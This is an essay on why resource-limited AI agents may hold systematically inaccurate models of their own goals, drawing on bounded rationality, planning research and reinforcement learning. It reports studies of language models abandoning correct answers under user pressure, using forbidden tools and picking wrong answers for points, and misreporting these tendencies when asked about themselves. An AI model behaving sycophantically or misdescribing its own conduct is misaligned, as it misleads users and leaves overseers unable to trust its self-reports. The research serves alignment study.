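# Why resource-bounded AI agents may hold systematically inaccurate models of their own goals

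## Goals, self-models and limited computation

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. To choose well, it needs a model of the world. If it plans ahead, it also needs some model of itself, because its later choices are part of the future it is planning for. No real agent has unlimited computation, so every model it holds leaves things out. The hypothesis is that capable AI agents will also hold simplified models of their own goals, and that those models will be wrong in predictable ways. No single work appears to argue for the whole hypothesis. Economics, psychology and AI research each supply some of the steps, and the rest are inferences.

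People can sincerely misdescribe what they want. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference-Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how much they wanted various traits in a romantic partner. They then compared the answers with how strongly each trait correlated with people's feelings about their partner, or about the person they most wanted as a partner. Both men and women understated the importance of good looks, women more so. Women overstated the importance of earning potential, and men understated it. Participants rated their partners' traits themselves, so good looks may seem more important than they are, because people may find someone attractive because they already like them. Even so, it seems unlikely that most participants were lying about their preferences.

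An AI assistant may describe itself as valuing accuracy, give a correct answer, and then drop it as soon as the user objects. Researchers call this sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured it with multiple-choice questions across a range of academic subjects. After the model answered, a simulated user insisted on a different option, and the researchers counted how many correct answers the model gave up. They also asked each model to predict its own rate. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, predicted 0% for every subject, although its measured rate varied by subject.

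Newer models have the same weakness. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) put eight leading models through ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing them. The models failed 26% to 64% of the scenarios that tested for sycophancy. The most common failure, at 33% of scenarios on average, was abandoning a sound position without new evidence.

### Objective, effective goal, self-model and report

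"The assistant's goal" can mean at least four things in a case like this.

| Term | Meaning | In the assistant's case (one possible reading) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the designer or the training process aims to have the agent achieve | Accurate, helpful answers |
| Effective goal | The weighting of outcomes that best predicts the agent's choices across situations | Accuracy, with a good deal of weight on the user's approval |
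| Goal self-model | The agent's internal representation of its effective goal, which it uses for planning, delegating or explaining | Accuracy and little else |
| Self-report | What the agent says about its goals or behaviour | "I would not give up a correct answer" |

Each of these can differ from the next. Training often causes the gap between objective and effective goal. Developers commonly have people compare a model's answers and then train the model towards the ones people prefer. If those people tend to prefer agreement, training strengthens agreement, whatever the developers wanted. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work that traced sycophancy partly to human judgments of this kind. These judgments may not be the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting findings. One group detected a sycophantic tendency very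 early in training, while another found that giving way grows mainly at the stage that uses human preferences.

An effective goal is a weighting, and estimating it takes more than one test. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, the share of scenarios in which they gave way without good reason fell from 33% to 5%. But the same instruction made the models colder. In scenarios designed to test how models handle the user's feelings or choices, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. The space a model has for reasoning also matters. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models cannot finish reasoning, caving in and correcting a real mistake look like a single tendency to change the answer. With longer replies the two can be distinguished, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. *Not One Belief*, however, reports that empty challenges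 led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. Differences in reply length might explain the disagreement, though this is a guess. An observer who tested only one prompt and one reply length could get the weighting badly wrong.

The hypothesis about limited computation mainly concerns the gap between effective goal and goal self-model. It is the hardest of the three to observe, because neither side of it is open to view. An observer has to infer the effective goal from choices, and the self-model from plans, explanations and reports. (Whether there is always a definite effective goal to infer is itself in dispute.)

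The last gap, between self-model and self-report, is more familiar. An agent may describe its goals differently from how it models them, out of tact, strategy or habit. A language model may also repeat a phrase that training has made likely, without drawing on any self-model.

### Mistakes and lies

An agent lies when it asserts something it disbelieves. It makes a mistaken self-report when its report matches its self-model but the self-model doesn't match its effective goal. If the self-model is wrong, a lie about the agent's goals can be true. Suppose an assistant believes it cares only about accuracy, but claims to crave approval because it expects the claim to please. The assistant is lying, but its claim is true if its effective goal does give weight to approval.

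Lying about ordinary facts can be tested in a workable way. MASK, one of the benchmarks Blandfort and Pawar used, first records a model's answer to a neutral question, which stands in for the model's belief. It then adds instructions that press the model to assert the opposite. If the model contradicts its neutral answer, the benchmark counts that as a lie. Questions about a model's own conduct are harder to test this way, because "would you misuse this tool?" is hardly neutral however one words it.

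Blandfort and Pawar used a technique from survey research to test whether models hide what they know about their own behaviour. The model says how many items on a list it would do, without saying which ones. Comparing its answers for lists with and without a sensitive item gives an estimate of how often it would do that item. If models knew their own tendencies and were hiding them, these estimates should have correlated at least somewhat with their actual behaviour. The correlation was 0.00, which favours the explanation that the models didn't know their own tendencies.

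Blandfort and Pawar also asked models how often they would pick a wrong answer because it earned more points. One Gemini model predicted 75% on average, but its prediction dropped to zero when the question described explicitly what the behaviour amounted to. That looks like impression management, though a sincere but idealised self-model could produce the same drop. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that their methods cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting, which matters for any claim about self-models that rests on self-reports alone.

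### Resource rationality

The argument for expecting an agent to simplify its own goals starts in economics. The traditional theory assumes an agent that knows its options, assigns a number (a utility) to every possible outcome, and picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probability. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence of people doing these calculations in choices of any complexity. In his example, a person selling a house settles on $15,000 as the lowest acceptable price and can take the first offer of at least that much. Simon called this kind of rule satisficing.

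Ignoring finer differences in value can greatly reduce the computation needed to choose a move. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. Simon looked only for clearly winning positions and had to examine fewer than a hundred lines in each of two test positions.

Part of this simplification applies to the pay-off function, the agent's own scale for valuing outcomes. The house seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but the rule treats both as "satisfactory". Simon answered this objection by noting that offers often come one at a time, so the seller never faces that choice, and that a two-step scale can be a fair approximation when extra money matters less and less. Although Simon was not writing about self-knowledge, a seller who consulted only the rule and reported "I want at least $15,000" would be leaving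 out a real preference, and the same reasoning extends easily to AI agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Simon's ideas to current systems, treating choosing tools, delegating, asking humans for help and deciding to stop as ways of allocating limited resources to a goal.

Satisficing describes how a limited agent might behave, but not what the best limited agent would do. Russell and Subramanian took up that question in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They start from the fact that perfect rationality is impossible outside trivial settings, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. A program that eventually gets the right answer is not much use either. Their chess example finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Having the agent first work out how much thinking each decision deserves also takes time,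 and that calculation is often harder than the original problem.

Russell and Subramanian proposed evaluating whole programs instead of individual actions. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine and environment if no other program the machine can run would perform better in that environment. Because only performance matters under this definition, a bounded-optimal program could contain an accurate account of its own goals, a rough one, or none, though Russell and Subramanian do not draw this conclusion.

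Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, brought this standard into psychology under the name resource rationality: the theory that a good mind makes the best use of limited computation, counting the cost of thinking against its benefit. For a single decision, the best heuristic, or rule of thumb, is

h* = the h in H that maximises 𝔼[u(result) | s₀, h, E, B] − 𝔼[cost(t, ρ, λ) | s₀, h, E, B]

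Here 𝔼 means "the expected value of", and the symbols after each vertical bar are the conditions for that average. An example with seven gambles, adapted from the paper's with invented numbers, shows what each symbol means.

- *h* is a heuristic and *H* the set of heuristics that this particular brain, *B*, can carry out. Take two: "accept the first gamble that pays at least $5" and "inspect all seven and take the best".
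- *s₀* is the starting point, meaning what the person has observed and believes so far. *E* is the environment, here the kinds of gamble on offer.
- *u(result)* is the utility of what the heuristic leads to. Suppose the first rule yields $7.60 on average and the second $8.40.
- *t* is how long the heuristic runs, *ρ* the mental resources it ties up, and *λ* the price of those resources, in terms of what else the person could have done with them. Suppose that inspecting one gamble costs 30 cents' worth of attention.

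If the first rule usually stops after two gambles, it nets $7.60 minus $0.60, or $7.00. The full search nets $8.40 minus $2.10, or $6.30, so the first rule is better. If attention costs 10 cents a gamble instead, the first rule nets $7.40 and the full search nets $7.70, so the full search is better. How much simplification is rational therefore depends on how many resources computation uses, and an agent has less reason to simplify when computation uses few.

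In Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution, cognitive development and learning have already done most of the optimising, so people can use the resulting heuristic without solving this equation in their heads. For an AI system, the natural counterpart to these processes is training. If training plays the same role, an agent could have a simplified model of its goals without having chosen to simplify it, and without any sign that something is missing.

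Goals themselves may save computation. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues, 2023) builds on the proposal that goals exist to reduce the planning needed for good decisions. In its simulation, agents that could look only one step ahead ran a farm. They scored 0.696 on average when given a well-chosen subgoal to reach first, and 0.069 when they pursued the final goal directly. A short-sighted agent can therefore do far better by pursuing something other than its final goal. It might also mistake the subgoal for its final goal, but the simulation did not test that.

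Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present resource rationality as a method for building models more than a finished theory. Researchers can revise their assumptions about the resources thinking requires when predictions fail, which makes the method flexible but hard to refute. Applying it to machines adds another problem. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues that human thought has its character because people live short lives, have one brain each and cannot copy its contents to anyone else. AI systems can learn from far more data than a lifetime holds, run on added hardware and copy what they learn, so we should expect human traits in them only where they face the same constraints. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues) still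 applies the framework to the problem of making AI systems act well among people whose values differ.

### Systematic distortion and random noise

A simplified self-model will contain errors, and it matters whether they are random noise or systematic distortion, meaning errors in a predictable direction. Someone who guesses how much they drink each week, sometimes two glasses too high and sometimes two too low, will be about right on average. But someone who forgets every glass they had with lunch will guess too low every week, and asking them more often will not help.

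Limits on computation can produce random or systematic errors. An agent that decides on the basis of a few mental simulations will make somewhat random choices, but leaving out relevant variables tends to produce systematic errors. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model by the economist Xavier Gabaix in which a decision-maker attends to a handful of variables, fills in default values for the others, and picks the best action on that basis. Its errors lean towards the defaults. By analogy, an assistant whose self-model included the pull of accuracy but set the pull of approval to zero would consistently underestimate how much it caves. Nobody has shown that AI self-models work this way.

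Models' self-reports, at least, show systematic error. Blandfort and Pawar subtracted each measured rate from the rate the model had predicted and averaged the differences, so that random errors would tend to cancel and systematic ones would remain. On average, the predictions were 19 percentage points too low. On a test of whether models use forbidden tools under pressure, they were 42 points too low. The answers were also stable when the researchers repeated the questions, which rules out random answering. On sycophancy, a few models rated themselves most resistant in the subjects where they gave in most. These results don't identify limited computation as the cause. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that models have absorbed a general picture of AI assistants from text, and that nothing in training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies.

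### Four views

There are four main views of how well a capable agent will know its own goals. On the compression view, a partial picture of those goals is often best because it has the highest value of representation, which is the utility of acting on the picture minus a penalty for the resources needed to hold and use it. On the inference view, agents work out their goals by observing their own conduct, much as an outsider would, and can sometimes benefit from getting them wrong. On the discovery view, a model that reasons carefully about its users' goals is expected to apply the same reasoning to its own. The forum post *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover* supports this view. On the no-fact view, there may be no definite goal to be wrong about. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises this possibility by questioning whether internal goals cause goal-directed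 behaviour.

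## The case that a compressed picture of one's own goals is the efficient one

The compression view rests on an argument in six steps:

1. An agent that plans ahead, delegates work or explains itself needs some model of what it wants.
2. It cannot hold a complete and usable model of itself. Several works on AI theory argue for this.
3. It therefore has to leave things out, and the best model leaves out whatever does least to improve its choices. This is the standard of resource rationality, applied to models.
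4. People simplify in roughly this way when they plan. Experiments support this.
5. The same trade-off applies to an agent's model of its own goals. This is an inference.
6. The omissions will follow a pattern, so the goal self-model will contain systematic distortion. This follows only if the rest is right.

The first step of the argument holds only in some cases, because a system can pursue a goal without modeling it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without any model of its goal, and an AI agent might likewise act on an effective goal that exists only as a pattern across billions of parameters. The agent needs a goal self-model when it has to use the goal outside that process, such as to plan for next month, instruct a helper or answer a question. The argument therefore applies to how well an agent predicts and describes its own choices, and much less to how well it makes them.

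### Why a complete self-model is out of reach

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. A fully detailed model of that world would have to include a model of Emmy as big as she is, so she has to use a smaller one.

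Computer programs complicate this argument because a program can contain a full description of its own code, through a technique called quining, and an AI agent with access to its own files could read them. But to learn its effective goal from the code, the agent would have to work out what the code does in many different situations, which can take as much computation as running it. *Embedded Agency* makes a similar point about physics: an agent might know the true laws and starting conditions of its world and still be able to infer their consequences only very roughly.

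*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sketches a proof that every agent with limited computation has internal processes it is unaware of, where being aware of a process means observing it and having a predictive model of it. A process that was aware of itself would also have to be aware of its own awareness, then of that awareness, and so on without end, which would take more resources than any finite agent has. One process can monitor another, but every monitor uses resources, so there can be only finitely many. If the monitors form a ring, each monitoring the next, the paper counts the ring as one larger process, which by the same reasoning cannot be aware of itself. This step is questionable because each process in the ring would still have a monitor. The theorem also doesn't identify the unmonitored processes, which may have no bearing on goals.

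An approximate self-model can still be useful. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers an agent deciding whether to acquire more computing power. It cannot simulate its improved self because it doesn't yet have the computing power to run the simulation fast enough to be useful. Instead, it records its past actions and how valuable each turned out to be, and learns to predict value from action. Chess programs show that this can work. Their playing strength rises with search depth in a regular way, so one can estimate how good a deeper-searching program will be before building it. Hibbard sees no circularity in such a self-model, because an agent with a limited history and limited resources will learn only approximate models of both itself and its environment. This agent learns a summary of its own valuations, which is close to a model of its goals. Hibbard doesn't claim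 that the summary would err in any particular direction.

None of these arguments shows that goals are among the things an agent must leave out. A chess program's goal of winning takes one line to state, however large the program. The compression argument applies only if an agent's effective goals take a long time to describe or work out. That is plausible for language models, which weigh accuracy against other things differently depending on how an instruction is worded. *Embedded Agency* also raises the possibility that a human or AI agent does not fully understand its own goals. If it can't write out exactly what it wants, it will struggle to guarantee that a successor it builds will pursue the same thing.

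### What a good simplification keeps

If something has to go, there must be a standard for what to keep. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, supply one. They call a simplified picture of a task a construal, and define its value of representation as

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here *c* is the construal and π_c is the plan that would be best if the construal were the whole truth. U(π_c) is the utility of carrying out that plan in the real world, and C(c) is the cost of holding the construal, which they set equal to the number of elements in it. In their example, someone moving a coffee table across a living room considers the table but forgets the couch. The plan would work perfectly if the couch weren't there, but in the actual room the person stumbles over it, and U(π_c) includes the stumble.

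Ho and colleagues tested whether people's construals meet this standard by having them steer a dot through mazes. Each maze had black walls in the shape of a plus sign and a set of blue obstacles in full view. The model subtracts one point for every step and one for every obstacle in the construal, so an ideal planner includes an obstacle only if ignoring it would add more than about one step. In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve seven-obstacle mazes, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model divided the 84 obstacles into those probably worth including and those probably not, which matched the split between high and low awareness far better than chance would (χ² = 23.03, p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶).

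Ho and colleagues used a second set of mazes to test whether people just notice whatever lies near their route. These mazes included obstacles far from the best route but important for choosing it. Afterwards, 78 people said which of two places had held an obstacle, and the model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. The researchers also showed the same patterns to 88 people who had no route to plan, and had 80 others follow a trail of breadcrumbs along a route that an earlier participant had taken. What these two groups remembered could not fully explain what the planners remembered, so planning itself seems to make people selective. In a further version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and the model predicted which ones they would uncover. The model also held up against ten rival explanations, such as distance from the route.

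The evidence is weaker on how people arrive at good construals. To find the best one, Ho and colleagues had a computer try every combination of obstacles, make a plan for each and score it in the real maze. Seven obstacles give 128 combinations, so a person who worked this way would do far more planning than someone who used the full maze. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) proposes instead that people add objects to their picture as they need them while planning. In the two mouse experiments, this model's predictions correlated with what people uncovered at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the model of Ho and colleagues. In this model people still simplify, but they are not guaranteed to reach the best trade-off. By analogy, an agent that assembled a picture of its goals only when it needed one might describe them differently depending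 on what prompted it.

### From mazes to goals

In these maze experiments, participants might overlook an obstacle, but they always knew which square to reach. Ho and colleagues assume that the construal keeps the real task's utility function and simplifies only the account of what causes what. The experiments therefore don't test whether the formula extends to an agent's own goals.

The formula allows this step. Let *c* be a shortened list of the agent's goals, let π_c be the plan that would be best if that list were complete, and score the plan by the agent's full effective goal. But the agent may be unable to do this scoring. Someone who forgets an obstacle soon bumps into it, whereas an agent that planned from an incomplete list of its goals might judge the outcome by the same list and find nothing wrong. To deliberately pick the best summary of its goals, it would already have to know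 them in full.

Training could instead select self-models by rewarding agents whose plans and instructions turn out well. But the training reward determines which results count as good, and it may differ from the agent's effective goal. Where they differ, training would favour whichever self-model leads to rewarded behaviour, whether or not it describes the agent accurately.

Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives a more general way to think about the trade-off. Saving a photograph as a small file loses detail, and the theory gives the smallest number of bits that will keep the loss within a chosen limit:

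R(D) = the minimum of I(X; Z) such that 𝔼[d(X, Z)] ≤ D

*X* is the original and *Z* is the compressed version. I(X; Z) is the amount of information that *Z* carries about *X*. *d* measures the harm done by using *Z* in place of *X*, and *D* is the highest average harm one will accept.

*On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) reviews work in which *X* is an entire task, including its reward function. The agent begins without knowing how the task works or what earns reward. Learning all of this exactly might take more information than it could ever gather, so it aims to learn a compressed version. Such an agent can rationally settle for a rough account of what earns reward, which is closer to a compressed picture of goals than anything in the maze examples. However, the reward function is still part of the task,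 and learning what earns reward is different from modelling what one wants.

In the version that Arumugam and colleagues set out in detail, *d* depends on the largest error a summary makes about the value of any action in any situation. A summary that was badly wrong about one rare situation would score as poorly as one that was equally wrong everywhere. The value of representation instead depends on expected utility, so rare errors count for little unless they lose a lot of utility. An efficient self-model will drop rarely relevant goals only if efficiency is measured by something like this average. An agent whose training severely punished its worst mistakes might keep those goals in its self-model.

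*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes a small simulation in which an agent chooses among three options. The agent expects average rewards of −1, 0 and 1, with some uncertainty about each. The simulation penalizes the agent for letting its beliefs about the options influence its choice. When the penalty is low, the agent picks each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best. As the penalty rises, it stops picking the worst option, and then the middle one. When the penalty is very high, it chooses at random.

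### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent delegates a choice between two data suppliers to a helper. The agent's effective goal gives weight to five attributes: quality (0.50), low price (0.30), privacy (0.12), delivery speed (0.05) and ease of use (0.03). The agent briefs the helper from its goal self-model, which may contain only the largest of these weights, and the helper picks the supplier with the higher weighted score. Assume the suppliers' scores on the attributes are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1.

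The benefit of a brief is how much better the helper does than a coin toss, judged by the agent's true weights. If the brief keeps only the largest few weights, the benefit is the square root of the sum of their squares, divided by √π. With two weights, that is √(0.50² + 0.30²) ÷ √π, or 0.583 ÷ 1.772 = 0.329. Suppose we subtract 0.01 from the benefit for each weight the agent has to work out and pass on.

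| Weights in the brief | Gain over a coin toss | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.282 | 0.01 | 0.272 |
| Quality, price | 0.329 | 0.02 | 0.309 |
| Quality, price, privacy | 0.336 | 0.03 | 0.306 |
| All but ease of use | 0.337 | 0.04 | 0.297 |
| All five | 0.337 | 0.05 | 0.287 |

The brief with two weights is best. It loses only 2.5% of the gain that the full list would bring. About 7% of the time, the helper picks a different supplier than the agent would have, mostly when the two suppliers are nearly equally good. The agent would find little evidence in the results that its brief was incomplete.

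Now the agent starts buying medical records, whose suppliers differ much more on privacy, with a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1. The agent's weights haven't changed, but privacy now has more effect than quality on which supplier it would prefer, because 0.12 × 5 is 0.60. The old brief was a nearly harmless self-model before but is now seriously misleading. It gains 0.329, about 30% less than the 0.473 the full list would gain, and the helper picks the wrong supplier roughly one time in four.

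The result also depends on the penalty for each weight included. Two weights are best if the penalty is between about 0.007 and 0.047 per weight. Below that range, it is best to include privacy too, and below about 0.0004, it is best to include everything. This makes the argument hard to apply to AI, because a language model with billions of parameters can store five numbers using almost none of its capacity. If the penalty is to explain a distorted self-model, it must come from something other than storage. Working out the weights from one's own conduct could take a lot of computation, and so could keeping track of them during another task. A real effective goal may also involve thousands of considerations instead of five.

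### The errors to expect

In the example, whether the agent drops an attribute depends on how much it cares about that attribute multiplied by how much the options usually differ in it. An attribute with a weight of 0.60 but a standard deviation of only 0.05 would be no more useful in the brief than ease of use. An agent could therefore leave out something it cares about a great deal. Similarly, people describing what they look for in a restaurant mention the food and the price but not the absence of poison, which matters far more to them but almost never differs between restaurants. Leaving out some goals also makes the remaining ones look more important than they are. An agent that thought it wanted only quality and price would give them shares of 62.5% and 37.5%, instead of 50% and 30%.

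An efficient self-model can also leave out differences between situations. Suppose an assistant gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2 with most users, but 0.5 each with the one user in ten who insists on being right. Averaged over all users, the weights are 0.77 and 0.23. If the assistant used these averages to brief a helper, under the same assumptions as before, the helper would lose 0.1% of the available gain with ordinary users and 12% with insistent ones. The expected loss over all users is about 0.005. Using a separate pair of weights for insistent users would itself add a loss of 0.02, so the averages are more efficient, even though they poorly describe how the assistant behaves under pressure.

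Another error comes from relying on what is typical. Suppose that the weight on approval is normally distributed across assistants, and that an assistant has only *R* bits to represent its own. If the harm from an error grows with its square, a standard result in rate-distortion theory is that the best estimate will, on average, move a fraction 1 − 2^(−2R) of the way from the typical weight to the true one. If the typical weight is 0.10 and this assistant's is 0.30, its average estimate would be 0.25 with one bit, 0.20 with half a bit and 0.10 with none.

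These errors cancel out across many assistants, because some have weights above the typical value and others below it, but they are predictable for any one unusual assistant. If assistants share too flattering an idea of what is typical, the errors won't cancel even across the group. An assistant with no information about itself would describe a typical assistant, which may be what some language models do.

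### Shortcuts in modelling minds

Research on how people and animals understand minds offers two precedents for a model that is inaccurate because it uses few cognitive resources. In *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026) ask how an observer with limited capacity should predict what someone else will do. In their main simulation, an item goes into one of three boxes. Another person sees this happen 20% of the time. Then, 5% of the time, the item moves to a randomly chosen box without the person noticing. The observer always knows where the item is and has to predict where the person will look for it.

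Quillien and Taylor-Davies computed the best strategy for each level of capacity. An observer with plenty of capacity can represent where the person thinks the item is. One with little capacity does best to record only whether the person knows where it is. If the person knows, the observer predicts that they will go to the item's real location. If the person doesn't know, it treats the boxes as about equally likely. This strategy fails when the person has a false belief, but that happens only when they see the item go in and then miss a move, which occurs 1% of the time, so the failure has little effect on average. Other primates often fail false-belief tests in the same way, whereas young children tend to predict that the person will look where the item really is.

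A little more capacity can make a prediction worse. When the item moved and then returned to its original box, the person still went to the right place. The low-capacity observer treated the person as ignorant and predicted their choice less accurately than an observer with no capacity, which favoured the item's real location.

The strategy saves effort because the observer reuses the model of the world it already has. When Quillien and Taylor-Davies counted that model as an additional use of the observer's resources, the strategy no longer emerged. They leave the modelling of goals to future research, but an AI agent could conceivably use the same shortcut on itself. An assistant already has a detailed picture of what assistants should want, because its instructions and training text describe it. The model of its own goals that takes the least effort would be a pointer to that picture, in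 effect "I want what I should want". This model would be right only where the agent's effective goal matches the objective, and an overseer most needs to know about the cases where they diverge.

Greater capacity might not stop agents from relying on a compressed picture of their goals. Where false beliefs were rare, high-capacity observers in the simulation still relied on knowledge by default. They represented beliefs only when necessary, but they did so then and predicted well. The analogy therefore gives some reason to expect capable agents to describe themselves by their role most of the time, but less reason to expect them to miss a large divergence between that role and their goals.

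Graziano (2020), in *What makes us so certain that we're conscious?*, applies a similar idea to the mind's model of itself. In Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain uses a simplified model of attention to control its attention, much as it uses a model of the body to control the body. The model leaves out the mechanism, and people come to believe they have a kind of non-physical power to take hold of things with their minds. Graziano describes the model as "more efficient than accurate".

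Graziano imagines a machine that represents its own attention as a moray eel darting around the world. If the machine could talk, it would report an eel. Graziano also imagines a machine that has no attention but whose self-model depicts a conscious essence, and this machine would report being conscious. By the same reasoning, a machine could sincerely report a goal that it doesn't have. Graziano treats it as logically certain that a system's claims about itself depend on the information it has about itself. The claim that a model of attention evolved because it helps to control attention is a hypothesis, and Graziano accepts that the data do not yet clearly distinguish between the many theories of consciousness. Attention also differs from goals in that a brain uses its model of attention constantly, so serious errors would soon cause trouble, whereas an agent might rarely have to rely on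 its model of its own goals.

### Could any error pass as efficient?

Resource rationality can be used to excuse almost any mistake, since someone can usually think of a resource penalty that would have made the mistake worthwhile. The best protection is to fix the penalty before looking at the errors. Ho and colleagues did this by setting a penalty of one unit per obstacle and registering their predictions in advance. Nobody has yet done the same for an agent's model of its goals, but we can say what results would count against the compression argument.

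An efficient self-model should leave out what seldom changes the agent's choices, so compression is a poor explanation for leaving out something that changes them often. It is hard to explain the omission of sycophancy this way, because models gave way to pushback so often in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues that a good summary of their goals should include the tendency. A defender could reply that users rarely push so hard in ordinary use. That might be true, but the reply is weak without evidence from ordinary use.

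Errors should also shrink when thinking takes up less of an agent's limited resources or when mistakes about its goals do more harm. If the agent in the example had ample time to think and still omitted privacy after hundreds of bad purchases of medical records, limited resources would no longer be a good explanation. Nor would they explain an agent that misdescribed its goals in a toy task where it had only two.

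The direction of an error also helps show whether saving effort explains it. A shortcut may leave an estimate short of the truth, but it shouldn't move the estimate away from the evidence. Some psychologists have raised this objection using the size-weight illusion. When people lift a large box and a small box of equal weight, the small one feels heavier, although they would expect the large one to be. If an agent lowered its estimate of how much it cares about approval each time it saw evidence that it cares, it would be making this sort of error, and self-flattery or strategy would explain the error better than saving effort. Self-flattery or strategy would also better explain a self-model that dropped only unflattering goals and kept flattering ones that mattered just as little.

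The argument could also fail because it assumes that some process selected the self-model for its usefulness. If training doesn't reward self-knowledge, as Blandfort and Pawar suspect, a model's account of its goals could be wrong simply because nothing corrected it, not because of a trade-off between accuracy and efficiency.

A fair test needs a task in which the missing detail matters. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) argues similarly about perception, saying that researchers can rule out a complex representation only when success at the task requires one. In the original market for data, an agent that briefed its helper with two weights would get almost the same results as one that used all five, so the results would reveal little about its self-model. In the market for medical records, the results would differ enough to distinguish the two agents. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware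 inverse planning* (2025) builds on the work of Ho and colleagues to infer from people's behaviour what they ignored when planning. Researchers could try something similar with the instructions an agent gives its helpers, but they would still need to measure its effective goal separately, because a goal that the agent leaves out of its instructions looks just like a goal it doesn't have.

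## How limits change what drives an agent while its stated goal stays the same

The compression argument is about how much of a fixed effective goal an agent's self-model would keep, but limited computation can also change the effective goal itself. A designer who wants a limited agent to do well at one thing may get the best results by making it pursue something else. If the agent still describes its goal in the designer's terms, the description will be wrong even without compression.

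### The optimal reward problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called reward. Designers normally use the same reward to evaluate the agent and to guide its behaviour. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) separates the objective reward, which measures how well the agent serves the designer, from the internal reward, which the agent tries to maximise. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of a chess program whose designer wants it to win. Wins are too rare to teach the program much, so it might help to reward it for capturing the opponent's queen as well.

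Sorg writes the designer's problem roughly as follows:

R* = the R in 𝓡 that maximises 𝔼[U(h) | R, G, M]

*R* is a possible internal reward, and 𝓡 is the set of rewards the designer can choose from. The agent *G*, with all its limits, interacts with its environment *M* to produce a history *h* of everything the agent observes and does, which the designer scores as U(h). If 𝓡 includes the objective reward, the best internal reward must score at least as high as the objective reward, but it need not resemble it.

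Sorg and colleagues compare the best agents a designer could build under different restrictions. Four of their six types matter most here:

| | Limited agent | Unlimited agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Pursues the objective reward** | Often falls short of the best possible score | Gets the best possible score |
| **Pursues the best internal reward** | Does at least as well, and often better | Gets the same score |

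The 2010 paper conjectured that unlimited agents gain nothing from a separate internal reward. Sorg later derived this from the definitions. The unlimited set contains every possible way of behaving, so the best agent in it already gets the highest achievable score.

### A forager that eats more by pursuing something else

Sorg and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. One worm is always at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise.

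In one experiment, the bird could see a worm only when it stood on the same square. It could plan very far ahead, but its model of the world kept no record of which corridors it had checked since its last meal. The researchers looked for the best mixture of a reward for eating and a reward for novelty. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/c, where *c* was the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. It was 0 for an action the bird had just taken and 0.9 for one it had last taken ten steps earlier.

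| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Limited, rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Limited, with the best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded, keeping track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random. It probably kept returning to the place where it had first found a worm, although the next worm always appears somewhere else. The best internal reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty. A bird with this reward kept moving between corridors and ate 65% as much as the unbounded agent.

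In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and reaching a meal could require looking eight steps ahead. A bird that planned no steps acted randomly whatever its reward, and a bird that planned eight or more did as well as possible with the objective reward. At depths in between, the best internal reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two steps further.

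The best internal reward also depends on the kind of limit. In a third world, the bird couldn't tell two squares of a dark room apart. When rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best internal reward penalized places that the bird's model predicted badly, with a weight of −0.963, so the bird took the long way round. It then ate 0.0895 worms per step, up from 0.0138 and close to the optimum of 0.0903. Sorg compares this kind of reward to anxiety.

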